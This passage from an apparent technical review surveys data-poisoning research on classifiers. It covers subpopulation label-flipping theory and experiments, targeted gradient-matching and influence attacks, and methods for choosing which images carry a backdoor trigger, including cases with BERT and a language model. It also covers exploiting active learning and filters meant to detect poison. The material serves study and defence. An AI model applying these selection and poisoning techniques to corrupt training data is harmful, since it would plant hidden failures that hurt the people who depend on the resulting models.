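A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many of the rare groups have only one image in the training set.

A model has memorised an image's label if it predicts that label when the image is in the training data but probably wouldn't otherwise. Feldman proves that, on long-tailed data, a learner has to memorise the labels of lone images to get close to the best possible accuracy. The learner can't distinguish lone images that belong to a group that will appear again from outliers, so ignoring all lone images raises the error rate. In his numerical example, about 17% of 50,000 samples appear only once, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the optimum.

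If a group's only image has the wrong label, the training data contains no better evidence about that group, so the classifier should learn the wrong label. When the group has many other images, the classifier can learn the right label from them. An attacker therefore needs more poison for a larger group.

Memorising one image's label affects other images only if predictions within a group tend to change together, which Feldman calls coupling. He proves that this happens in some linear classifiers but argues only that it is likely in deep networks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far his results extend to more typical datasets. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) adds that his work gives no conditions that guarantee successful learning from natural data.

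Feldman's groups depend on the representation the learner uses, so they don't have to match categories that people recognise. A combination such as "older people with pale skin" may not be a group in his sense.

### Why the majority label wins

Jagielski and colleagues simplify this model to prove a limit on defence. They call a learner locally dependent if its prediction for a group depends only on the training labels of that group. Suppose that a group has *a* correct labels and *b* wrong ones, and the learner must predict the same label for every member. Predicting the correct label produces *b* training errors, and predicting the wrong one produces *a*. A learner that minimises training errors therefore picks whichever label is more common in the group, regardless of the labels in other groups.

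Their theorem assumes two classes, groups that don't overlap, and a learner that knows which group each example belongs to and minimises the number of training errors. For any dataset of n examples from k groups, some attack using at most n/k poisoned examples leaves every locally dependent learner with less than a 50% chance of returning the same classifier as before.

The proof takes the smallest group, which has at most n/k members, and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. Both labels are then equally common in the group, and nothing in the training data shows which half is genuine. This is only a tie, so the attacker needs one more example to force the error.

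When groups differ in size, the smallest may have far fewer than n/k members. If its share of the distribution is w, an attack of fewer than 2wn examples suffices with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). For n = 1,000 examples, k = 5 groups and w = 1%, this lowers the limit on the attack size from 200 examples to 20, with a stated probability of at least 99.3%. The proof misstates the inequality used to derive this probability. The standard version gives 96.4%, which barely changes the conclusion.

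The result covers only defences that work from the training data alone. A developer who has other trustworthy information, such as a carefully labelled validation set, can use it to distinguish the genuine labels from the flipped ones.

Gupta and colleagues extend the theorem from the smallest group to any group. They also replace strict local dependence with a quantity δ that limits how much the learner's predictions for one training example can differ from its predictions for a random member of the same group. For two classes, this difference is the difference in the probability of predicting a given label. They prove the theorem for δ = 0 and argue, without proof, that learners with a small δ should be vulnerable too.

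In this theorem, the attacker flips existing labels instead of adding examples. The theorem gives the size of the attack as 2w_i n, twice the expected number of examples in the group, which is usually more labels than the group has. The number is this large because the proof allows for a group that happens to be much bigger than expected. The argument requires flipping only slightly more than half of the group's labels.

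A small δ doesn't guarantee that a learner follows the majority in each group. A model that gave every image the same label would have δ = 0, but poisoning one small group wouldn't change its answers. The learner must also be able to change its answer for one group while keeping its answers for the others, which depends on its capacity.

### A group of 100 images

The table applies the majority rule to a group with 100 correctly labelled training images.

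| Attack | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Prediction for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | Right |
| Add 50 images (α = 0.5) | 100 | 50 | Right |
| Add 100 images (α = 1) | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Add 101 images | 100 | 101 | Wrong |
| Add 200 images (α = 2) | 100 | 200 | Wrong |
| Flip 50 labels | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| Flip 51 labels | 49 | 51 | Wrong |

In theory, one extra image can take the group's accuracy from 100% to zero. In real networks, accuracy falls more gradually. At α = 0.5, the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters on VGG-16 lost 29.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, even though two-thirds of the labels in each group were still correct. At α = 2, two-thirds of the labels were wrong, but no group in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments fell to 0% accuracy.

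A likely reason is that each prediction depends on the training images nearest to the test image, not on the group as a whole. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on images with deliberately wrong labels. A network's prediction tended to be the most common label among nearby training images, and its output probabilities roughly matched the proportions of labels among those images.

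If wrong labels are spread at random through a group, some of these neighbourhoods will have a wrong majority by chance. Suppose that a prediction depends on the K nearest training images, all from the same group, and that a share s of the group's labels are wrong. For odd K, the probability of a wrong majority is

Σ_{j > K/2} C(K, j) sʲ (1 − s)^(K−j),

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from K. This is the two-class case of a formula that Drory and colleagues derive. The table gives the resulting error rates.

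| Images that decide each prediction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 11 nearest | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Whole group | 0% | Tie | 100% |

With smaller neighbourhoods, some predictions are wrong before poisoned samples are in the majority, and some are still correct afterwards. This fits the general pattern in the experiments, but it doesn't explain why VGG-16 lost only slightly more accuracy at α = 2 than at α = 1.

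Drory and colleagues also showed that the location of wrong labels matters as much as their number. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network remained almost 100% accurate when 20% of the labels were changed at random, but its accuracy fell to about 80% when the same share of wrong labels was concentrated in particular clusters. To concentrate them, they ran k-means on a clean network's representations of each class and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label, which is much like attacking one subpopulation in each class. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the loss of accuracy from concentrated wrong labels was close to the share of labels changed.

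When Drory and colleagues instead spread the wrong labels at random through each class, the networks resisted the errors until nearly half the labels were wrong. These experiments are good evidence that convolutional networks are locally dependent to some extent. They don't show what share of a cluster's labels must be wrong to change the network's predictions there, because relabelling a whole cluster leaves no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. Drory and colleagues also stopped training early, which limits memorisation, so networks trained for longer may be less resistant to scattered errors.

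### Do larger models suffer more?

Gupta and colleagues expected larger models to depend more on the labels of individual groups and therefore be easier to poison. They illustrated this with artificial two-dimensional data in 25 groups. Poisoning one group at α = 2 barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, because correctly labelled groups nearby held it in place. The boundary of a network with two layers of 300 units bent to fit the poisoned group.

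They then did 1,626 poisoning runs on census records, internet comments and photographs, and used annotations to define the groups. The table shows how much greater the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged over groups.

| Dataset | Models | Extra damage at α = 1 | Extra damage at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult (census records) | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
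| CivilComments (internet comments) | Four versions of BERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA (photographs) | ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet101 | 0% | 22% |

These are relative differences. If the smallest ResNet lost 10 points on average at α = 2, the largest would lose 12.2.

For the image experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained models on CelebA's 162,770 training photographs to predict each person's gender. They defined groups by hair colour, age, skin tone, build and whether the person had a beard, and kept those with at least 100 training images and ten test images. Their results refer to eight groups, although their appendix lists nine. They attacked each group at α = 1, 2 and 4 by flipping existing labels, so α was the ratio of wrong to correct labels within the group, and 80% of the labels were wrong at α = 4.

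At α = 2, the largest ResNet was less accurate than the smallest on six of the eight groups. This is only weak evidence that model size matters for images, because there were so few groups and average damage did not differ at α = 1.

The effect may be weaker on CelebA because all three networks were already large. They have 11, 26 and 45 million parameters, so even the smallest has dozens of parameters for every training image. The census models, by contrast, include a linear classifier that often can't treat one group separately. Capacity may matter a lot until a model can separate the group, and much less after that.

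The CelebA groups may also have fitted the theory poorly, because a group can contain both men and women and the attack inverts each label it changes. The network would therefore have to swap the two gender labels within the group, which is a more complicated rule than giving every member the same label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the census groups also mix both classes and the attack still badly damaged those models.

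Jagielski and colleagues' results show much larger differences between models, but other things changed along with capacity.

| Average target damage to the worst 5 clusters at α = 1, in percentage points | Smaller capacity | Larger capacity | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small network, then VGG-16 | 32.7 | 61.6 | Architecture, pretraining, clusters |
| UTKFace: VGG-16, last layer retrained, then all layers | 13.2 | 38.5 | Learning rate, clusters |
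| Film reviews: BERT, last layers retrained, then all layers | 2.9 | 12.9 | Clusters |

The CIFAR-10 comparison can't isolate the effect of model size, because pretraining may have given VGG-16 representations that separate the clusters more cleanly. The UTKFace comparison is more informative because the architecture and pretraining stay the same while the number of trainable parameters rises from about 8,000 to 134 million. However, the attacker's surrogate changes with the victim, so the two rows cover different clusters.

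Retraining more layers adds trainable parameters and also lets the representation change in response to the poison. Together, the results suggest that full retraining makes a network considerably more vulnerable, but they don't show that choosing a smaller network from the same family would give much protection.

Greater capacity could reduce the damage if it let a network memorise each poisoned image without changing its answers for similar images. It isn't clear that networks memorise examples this independently. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on randomised labels or pixels. They found that as the dataset grows, a network can memorise all of it after seeing each example fewer times, even when the examples have no structure in common. This hints that memorised examples aren't stored independently, but random data has no groups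 through which poisoned labels could spread.

A developer could try to limit memorisation directly, for example with differential privacy, which restricts the influence of any single example during training. Feldman cites an earlier experiment in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. His theory predicts that accuracy falls more for rare groups. The protection would also be weaker against a subpopulation attack than against a single bad label, because the attacker may add dozens or hundreds of examples with the same effect.

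### The dispute over group size

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups lost more accuracy. At α = 2, the average loss in the internet comments was 48% for a group of 314 and 79% for a group of 5,541. The smallest groups lost an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even at high poisoning rates. The largest groups lost about the same amount whatever the model. At α = 2, their losses differed between models by 2 points for comments and 1 for photographs.

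Damage varied most between models for medium-sized groups. On the group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, the smallest BERT lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82. The pattern was less clear in CelebA, which had few medium-sized groups. Size wasn't the only influence, since damage to a group of 3,111 comments differed by at most 22 points between models.

Rose and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between a group's size and how hard it was to attack. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure the amount of poison. Gupta and colleagues set it in proportion to the group's size, so larger groups receive more. The table shows how much this matters in CelebA at α = 2.

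| Images in the group | Labels flipped | Share of the whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 151 | 0.09% |
| 3,311 | 2,207 | 1.4% |
| 17,878 | 11,919 | 7.3% |
| 60,026 | 40,017 | 24.6% |

The attack on the largest group changes almost a quarter of the labels in the dataset.

Rose and colleagues instead measure difficulty relative to the whole training set. At a difficulty of 0.02, a group that makes up 1% of the data needs α = 2, but one that makes up 4% needs only α = 0.5, so an attack at α = 1 would succeed only against the larger group. If difficulty doesn't depend on group size, attacks at a fixed α should do more harm to larger groups, as Gupta and colleagues found.

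The two papers also use different models. Rose and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which a group's position among the other data can easily matter more than its size. A deep network can draw a boundary around a group, but may need many wrongly labelled examples to learn where to put it. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the model from the effect of the choice of measure. Both papers use the census data, but Gupta and colleagues analyse individual groups in detail only for comments and photographs.

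How researchers define groups may explain why attacks on small groups had such different effects in the image experiments. Attacks on CIFAR-10 clusters of about 121 images did heavy damage, and the number of clusters made little difference. The smallest annotated group in CelebA is larger, at 226 images, yet attacks on small annotated groups like it did little damage. Group definition doesn't explain Rose and colleagues' result, because they found no correlation with size for either k-means clusters or groups matched on attributes.

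Correctly labelled outsiders near an annotated group can dilute the poison, which may explain the difference. If N of them share a region of the representation with the group's m training images, the share of wrong labels there is

αm / (m + αm + N)

when the attacker adds images, and

αm / ((1 + α)(m + N))

when the attacker flips existing labels. The table gives these shares for α = 2.

| Images in the group | No outsiders, either attack | 900 outsiders, images added | 900 outsiders, labels flipped |
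|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 51.3% | 35.1% |
| 5,000 | 66.7% | 62.9% | 56.5% |

At a fixed α, an isolated cluster has the same share of wrong labels whatever its size, so its size should matter little. In a mixed region, wrong labels form a majority only when the group is large compared with the number of outsiders. Label flipping needs a larger group than adding images does, because it puts fewer wrong labels into the region for the same α. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar threshold, below which their attack did little damage.

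This calculation simplifies a great deal, because the number of outside images near a group probably varies from group to group. Researchers could test it by counting those images for each annotated group in a clean model's representation and checking whether the count predicts the damage better than the group's size does.

Other results show no simple relationship between group size and vulnerability. Smaller groups were more vulnerable on two of Kulkarni and colleagues' three scores for chest X-rays, but even their youngest age band was a far larger share of the data than the four smallest CelebA groups, which each made up less than 0.4%. A developer shouldn't assume that small groups are safe, because Gupta and colleagues' results apply to annotated groups, and a small, compact cluster can be highly vulnerable.

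### Vision transformers

The image experiments described so far all attacked convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of subpopulation poisoning on a vision transformer. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists FLIP, a 2023 label-flipping attack tested on a vision transformer, but its entry gives no results for particular groups of images.

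*Captured by Captions* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on model capacity and wrong labels. It measures memorisation in CLIP by comparing models trained with and without particular image-caption pairs. The average score was 0.457 with a large vision transformer and 0.438 with a smaller one. When some of the training captions were wrong, the pairs with wrong captions scored 0.586 and the correct pairs scored 0.440.

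Vision transformers can therefore memorise wrong captions strongly, and the larger one memorised slightly more overall. The experiment doesn't show whether a wrong caption changes the model's outputs for similar images, which a subpopulation attack requires. Repeating Gupta and colleagues' comparison with vision transformers of several sizes, using the same pretraining and target groups, would test this directly.

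## Choosing single images as targets or as carriers of the poison

In label flipping, the attacker's choice of group determines both which test images should fail and what kind of training image gets the wrong label. In other poisoning attacks, these are separate choices. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks particular test images and may make them fail by altering quite different training images. In a backdoor attack, any image with the trigger should fail, so the attacker only has to choose which training images carry the trigger.

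### Targets from the same cluster

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether targeted attacks work better when all the targets come from one ClusterMatch cluster. They aimed two existing attacks, unchanged, at either 30 images from one cluster or 30 images chosen at random.

One of these attacks, Witches' Brew, uses gradient matching. It slightly changes the pixels of training images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the targets with a wrong label would. The attacks used 500 poisoned images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and each set of targets came from a single class. The table shows the results of 24 attacks of each kind.

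| Average share of the 30 targets misclassified | Random targets | Clustered targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful attack | 30.0% | 95.1% |
| 5 most successful | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| 10 most successful | 11.4% | 26.4% |
| All 24 | 7.2% | 13.4% |

Clustering raised the average number of misclassified targets by 86%, but only from about two of the 30 to about four. All of the improvement came from the ten most successful attacks. Judging from the averages, the other 14 attacks made the model misclassify about 4% of the targets, whether or not the targets were clustered. Some clusters are therefore much better targets than others, and many are no better than a random set.

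The other attack uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how a small change to a training image would alter the model's loss on a test image. In the original 2017 experiment, one altered training image made a model misclassify 53% of 30 photographs of one researcher's dog. Jagielski and colleagues also altered a single image, but took their targets from a public collection of dog photographs, using ten clustered sets and ten random sets. The five most successful attacks on clustered sets made the model misclassify 60% of the targets on average, compared with 24% for random sets.

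The best attack of each kind reached 100%, so the other four in the top five averaged 50% for clustered sets and 5% for random ones. Successful attacks also took fewer optimisation rounds on clustered sets (250 compared with 380), but this comparison is weak because only one random set can have been completely misclassified.

Clustering probably helps because the same poison can affect several targets with similar representations. The results show that known images are easier to attack together when they are similar, but neither experiment measured whether the errors spread to unseen images in the same cluster.

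### How much single targets vary

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked images one at a time. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, 900 combinations in all, and repeated each attack on eight training runs. Their attacker alters 1% of the training images without changing any labels. The attacker also knows the training data and the victim's architecture, which is much more than a subpopulation attacker knows.

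The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the combinations, and in three or fewer for 17.44%. It succeeded far more often than attacks on sets of 30 targets, probably because all the poison was aimed at one image.

Xu and colleagues argue that averaging success rates over random targets makes attacks look more effective than they are, and recommend reporting success on the hardest targets. This is a good way to compare attacks, and it fits the case where an attacker needs one particular image to be misclassified. But an attacker who can choose among many images will choose an easy one, so the average understates the danger from that attacker.

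### Predicting difficulty without running an attack

Xu and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty that a developer can calculate from clean models. The main one, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the proportion of the time that a model classifies the image correctly during training. For an image x with the correct label y, M training runs and N passes over the data in each,

EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x) = y],

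where f_{m,n} is the model after pass n of run m, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes, so each image's score comes from 4,000 predictions. They expected images with low EPA to be easier to attack because a model whose answer keeps changing probably has the image near a decision boundary.

For each class, they attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on aeroplanes succeeded 47.28% of the time for high-EPA images and 93.83% for low-EPA ones. This comparison may overstate how well EPA predicts vulnerability to poisoning, because clean models already misclassify many low-EPA images. One photograph of a car had an EPA of 0.0275 and an attack success rate of 98.61%, but clean models almost never classified it correctly, so little of that success can be due to the poison.

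A second experiment avoids most of this problem. It used transfer learning, retraining only the last layer, and included only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The feature collision attack succeeded on 28.4% of low-EPA images and 1.2% of high-EPA ones. For the bullseye polytope attack, the rates were 94.7% and 49.8%. This is good evidence that EPA can separate very easy targets from very hard ones.

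EPA is much less useful for ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope and only −0.144 for gradient matching. A linear fit on EPA would therefore explain about 26% of the variation in success for the first attack and 2% for the second.

EPA also requires the correct label. The dominant prediction score (DPS) avoids this by replacing it with whichever label the models predict most often:

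DPS = max over labels j of (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x) = j].

An image that models consistently misclassify gets a high DPS but a low EPA. For about a fifth of CIFAR-10's test images, the most common prediction was wrong. DPS correlated more weakly with attack success (−0.390 and −0.095), and with 200 images the second correlation is too small to distinguish from chance.

Confidence at the end of training seems to take less compute than either, but it did not separate easy targets from hard ones in a test on aeroplanes that the attacker wanted the model to call birds. High-EPA images had an average final confidence of 0.9985 and an attack success rate of 46.8%. Lower-EPA images had a slightly higher confidence, 0.9999, yet the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. The test excluded lower-EPA images with a final confidence of 0.98 or less, so it shows only that final confidence can't distinguish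 between images the model is already sure about.

The choice of target can matter more than the amount of poison. For the ten images with the highest EPA, which were hard to attack, increasing the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set raised the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. For the ten with the lowest EPA, which were easy to attack, 0.1% was enough for a success rate of 70%, though some of these images may have been misclassified even without poison.

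EPA did not work on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In three of four comparisons, the images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions during training were noisy because 500 images per class were too few for it to learn the classes well. The relationship between EPA and difficulty of attack can reverse in a new setting, as the relationship between confidence and damage did for whole groups.

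The other two measures take account of the wrong label that the attacker wants. Poisoning distance is the smallest single training step that makes a clean model give image x the wrong label t:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; θ − ηg) = t}.

Here θ stands for the clean model's parameters and g is the gradient of the loss on x when its label is t. The second measure, τ, estimates how much poison would be needed to keep a model at the altered parameters, θ_p = θ − δg, despite the pull of the clean data:

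τ = max(0, ⟨θ_p, g_clean⟩ / C),

where g_clean is the average gradient on the clean data at θ_p, the angle brackets are a dot product, and C depends only on the number of classes. If less than a share τ of the training set is poisoned, training can't settle at θ_p. An attack might still succeed with less poison by reaching other parameters that also misclassify the image.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was easiest to produce with the one that was hardest. Both measures ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes, though the differences were small compared with the variation between images. Both failed for horses, where the success rates were 69% for the hardest label and 87% for the easiest.

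Poisoning distance takes about a second to calculate for all nine wrong labels and needs only a trained model, whereas EPA needs many training runs. It resembles Rose and colleagues' model loss difference, which also measures how far a model must depart from normal to make a particular error. A developer could average poisoning distance over the members of each cluster to compare groups quickly, but Xu and colleagues tested only single images.

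### Which training images carry a trigger

Early backdoor attacks added the trigger to randomly chosen training images. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* that some images contribute far more to the attack than others. They counted forgetting events, when a network gives a poisoned image the attacker's label at one point in training and a different label at the next. On CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice.

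Removing up to 40% of the poisoned images, starting with those the network never forgot, barely weakened the attack, whereas removing images at random weakened it from the start. Xia and colleagues then built a selection method that repeatedly replaces the least-forgotten images. It matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images, even though the researchers compared the best of only three runs of their method with the best of 30 random selections.

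These attacks gave the poisoned images a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. According to *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024), Gao and colleagues (2023) ranked such images by loss, gradient size and forgetting events. All three criteria favour images that are hard to learn. If an image is typical of its class, the model can learn its label from the ordinary content and ignore the trigger, whereas in an unusual image the trigger may be the easiest thing to learn from.

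Calculating those criteria requires a surrogate model trained on every class. Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who has images of only one class, and ranked those images by average distance to their nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation. The table shows how often a ResNet-18 victim gave triggered images the attacker's label when 10% of that class was poisoned. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs.

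| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, most distant | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Blended image | 37.6% | 52.9% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Wave pattern | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 57.1% |

Choosing unusual images helped in every case, but much less on traffic signs. The model was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so its representation may be less useful for identifying unusual traffic signs. The poisoned images also made up a smaller share of the training set on GTSRB (0.38%) than on CIFAR-10 (1%).

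In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of choosing which images to poison in attacks with wrong labels. Their own method groups a pretrained model's representations of the images into as many clusters as there are images to poison, then takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster. They tested each method with two triggers on three datasets. The CIFAR-10 attacks used 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set.

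| How the images were chosen | Success on CIFAR-10, patch trigger | Average success in all six tests | Selection time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% | 83.4% | Under 1 second |
| Forgetting events | 86.1% | 87.6% | 3,542 seconds |
| Distance between the model's prediction and the attacker's label | 91.1% | 91.1% | 354 seconds |
| Similarity of the image with and without the trigger | 85.7% | 88.2% | 43 seconds |
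| Amount of fine detail | 84.3% | 87.8% | 2 seconds |
| Estimated influence | 86.2% | 89.1% | 2,828 seconds |
| One image from each cluster | 98.3% | 96.3% | 21 seconds |

Choosing one image from each cluster had the highest average success in all six tests. The order of the other methods is less certain, because each method's results on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger varied by several points across five runs. Selecting images by forgetting events improved success by only about four points over random selection, even though the calculation took nearly an hour.

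Images near the centre of a cluster are typical, so this result seems to contradict the advice to choose unusual images. The difference probably comes from the labels. A mislabelled image is already hard to learn from its ordinary content, so the model tends to rely on the trigger whichever image the attacker picks. The attacker then mainly needs the trigger to work on every kind of image, and 20 images from the same few regions of the representation may not teach the model that. Consistent with this, a clustering method that gave more weight to the most unusual images achieved only about 51%, well below random selection.

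ClusterMatch puts all the poison into one cluster so that the errors stay there, while Yang and colleagues spread it over all the clusters so that the trigger works everywhere. This difference may explain why the latter method depends so little on the pretrained model. Covering the data broadly doesn't require the attacker's clusters to have the same borders as the victim's, but confining damage to one group might. With five different pretrained models, Yang and colleagues' average success on CIFAR-10 stayed between 95.5% and 98.3%, whereas clusters from ResNet-50 greatly weakened the subpopulation attack on VGG-16.

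The selected images also worked on victim models with other architectures, including a small vision transformer, where the success rate was 89.7%. But a choice that suits one attack may be poor for another, according to *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023). *Pick Your Poison* (2026) also found large differences outside image classification, with poison sets of the same size giving success rates from 3% to 80% on a language model.

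Most of this research measures how often the attack succeeds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) points out that earlier selection methods ignored whether the chosen images would help a backdoor resist defences, and it selects images by the model's confidence to improve that resistance. An attack that needs fewer poisoned images leaves a developer fewer to find, but each one is not necessarily harder to detect.

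### When the learner requests low-confidence images

In active learning, a model selects images from an unlabelled pool for people to label and add to the training set. It selects those likely to improve its performance most, which are often the ones it classifies with the least confidence. This saves labelling work, but an attacker can exploit it by supplying images that the model classifies with low confidence.

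*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a clean-label backdoor. The experiments started with a trained model and a pool of distorted images that it misclassified. The model selected 1% of the pool for labeling in each of ten rounds, and simulated annotators always gave correct labels. The attacker could see the model's parameters and poisoned 0.5% of the pool. In some tests, the attacker also adjusted the poisoned images to make the model's predictions on them less certain. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a wave-pattern trigger.

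| How the model chose images | Poisoned images requested, unadjusted | Poisoned images requested, adjusted | Attack success, unadjusted | Attack success, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the top two probabilities | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy (probability most evenly spread over the labels) | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
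| Lowest confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

A model that requests labels for a random 10% of the pool should request about 10% of the poisoned images, so poison makes up about 0.5% of the newly labelled data, the same share as in the pool. With the selection rule, the model requested 95.8% of the poisoned images, which raised that share nearly tenfold, to about 4.8%, without the attacker adding any more images. When Zhi and colleagues forced the model to request every poisoned image in the first round, the success rate was 46.0%, about the same as with the lowest-confidence rule.

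Selecting low-confidence images doesn't always pick up more poison than random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a second trigger, the highest-entropy rule selected only 2.0% of the unadjusted poisoned images, compared with 12.8% for random selection. Adding the trigger can make a model more certain about an image. After the poisoned images were adjusted, the same rule selected 62.2% of them. The attack can also fail when the poison enters the training set. In one comparison, the second trigger succeeded only about 10% of the time even though every poisoned image was selected.

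The attack also depended on access to the victim model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poisoned images using a model with a different architecture, or even the same architecture trained from a different random start, the victim model selected them about as often as random selection would. Different models are often uncertain about different images. A developer can therefore weaken this attack by keeping the current model's parameters private. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising the selection rule or combining several rules, but did not test either defence.

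## Finding the poisoned images in the training data

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to find the poisoned images and delete them. Label flipping makes this difficult because each poisoned image is an ordinary photograph with the wrong label. To detect a wrong label, a filter has to estimate the right one. Most filters do this with a model trained on the suspect data, so the poison has influenced that model.

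### How the filters work

Jagielski and colleagues tested several existing filters against their attack. Two of these, TRIM and ILTM, are the same procedure when applied to neural networks, and both filter out images with a high loss. A developer who believes that m of the n training images are poisoned first trains a model on all n, calculates the loss on each image, and trains a new model on the n − m images with the lowest loss. The developer then uses the new model to recalculate the loss on all n images, so an image dropped in one round can return in the next. The process repeats until the selection stops changing.

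SEVER looks at the gradient g_i of the loss on each training image i. It finds the direction v along which these gradients vary most and gives each image the score

score_i = (v · (g_i − ḡ))²,

where ḡ is the average gradient. It removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The reasoning is that a few poisoned images can change a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions.

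The spectral signatures method uses the same formula but replaces the gradients with representations, and compares only images with the same label. It removes the images that lie furthest out along the main direction of variation.

Activation clustering also examines one label at a time. It runs k-means with two clusters on the representations of the images with that label and treats the smaller cluster as suspect. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes this family of defences as a search for small clusters within a label. If some of the images labelled "woman" are really of men, they may form a cluster of their own. But k-means returns two clusters even when every label is correct, so a developer who always deletes the smaller one will delete many images from a clean dataset.

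Researchers developed TRIM and SEVER to defend against availability attacks, and activation clustering and spectral signatures to defend against backdoors. A subpopulation attack lowers accuracy, as an availability attack does, and its poison is a small, unusual subset of the data, as in a backdoor attack.

### Tests on face photographs

The image tests used the UTKFace gender classifier, a VGG-16 with only its last layer retrained on 7,000 clean images plus the poison. Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters by flipping labels and ran two filters, TRIM and SEVER, for up to five rounds. They gave both filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows the four clusters that the attack harmed most at α = 2 when no filter was used.

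| Target damage at α = 2, in percentage points | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaged cluster | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely repaired the most damaged cluster, where accuracy ended slightly higher than under the clean model. It didn't help the fourth cluster, where the accuracy loss went from 24 to 26 points. In a cluster with 35 test images, that increase would be less than one image, so it isn't evidence that TRIM made the damage worse. SEVER reduced the damage to all four clusters but left each with a loss of 17 or 18 points.

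Both filters also lowered the average damage to the four worst clusters at the other poisoning rates. At α = 1, it fell from 19.0 points to 13.8 with TRIM and 9.3 with SEVER. At α = 0.5, it fell from 13.0 points to 2.3 with TRIM and 4.5 with SEVER. These averages overstate the filters' benefit, because some of the worst-hit clusters would probably have shown less damage in a second training run even without a filter.

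An earlier version of the paper avoids this problem by reporting TRIM's effect on all the clusters. At α = 1, damage rose in 42% of them and fell in 40%. Even at α = 2, it fell in only half. Many clusters had little damage to repair, so some of these changes are probably noise. But a reliable filter should have produced many more decreases than increases.

For the two backdoor filters, Jagielski and colleagues report results on the single most damaged cluster at α = 1.

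| | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images found | 100% | 45% |
| Share of the training set removed | 25.7% | 15% |
| Target damage without the filter | 22.2 points | 22.2 points |
| Target damage with the filter | 18.8 points | 29.0 points |

The paper doesn't state how many poisoned images there were, but the cluster had about 40 training images, so an attack at α = 1 would add about 40. The 45% detection rate for spectral signatures fits this estimate, since 45% of 40 is a whole number, 18. The training set would then contain 7,040 images, of which activation clustering removed about 1,809. All but 40 of those were clean, so it discarded roughly 44 clean images for every poisoned one.

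Spectral signatures removed about 1,056 images, of which 18 were poisoned, or 58 clean images for each poisoned one. This is better than chance, because deleting 15% of the images at random would have removed about six poisoned ones.

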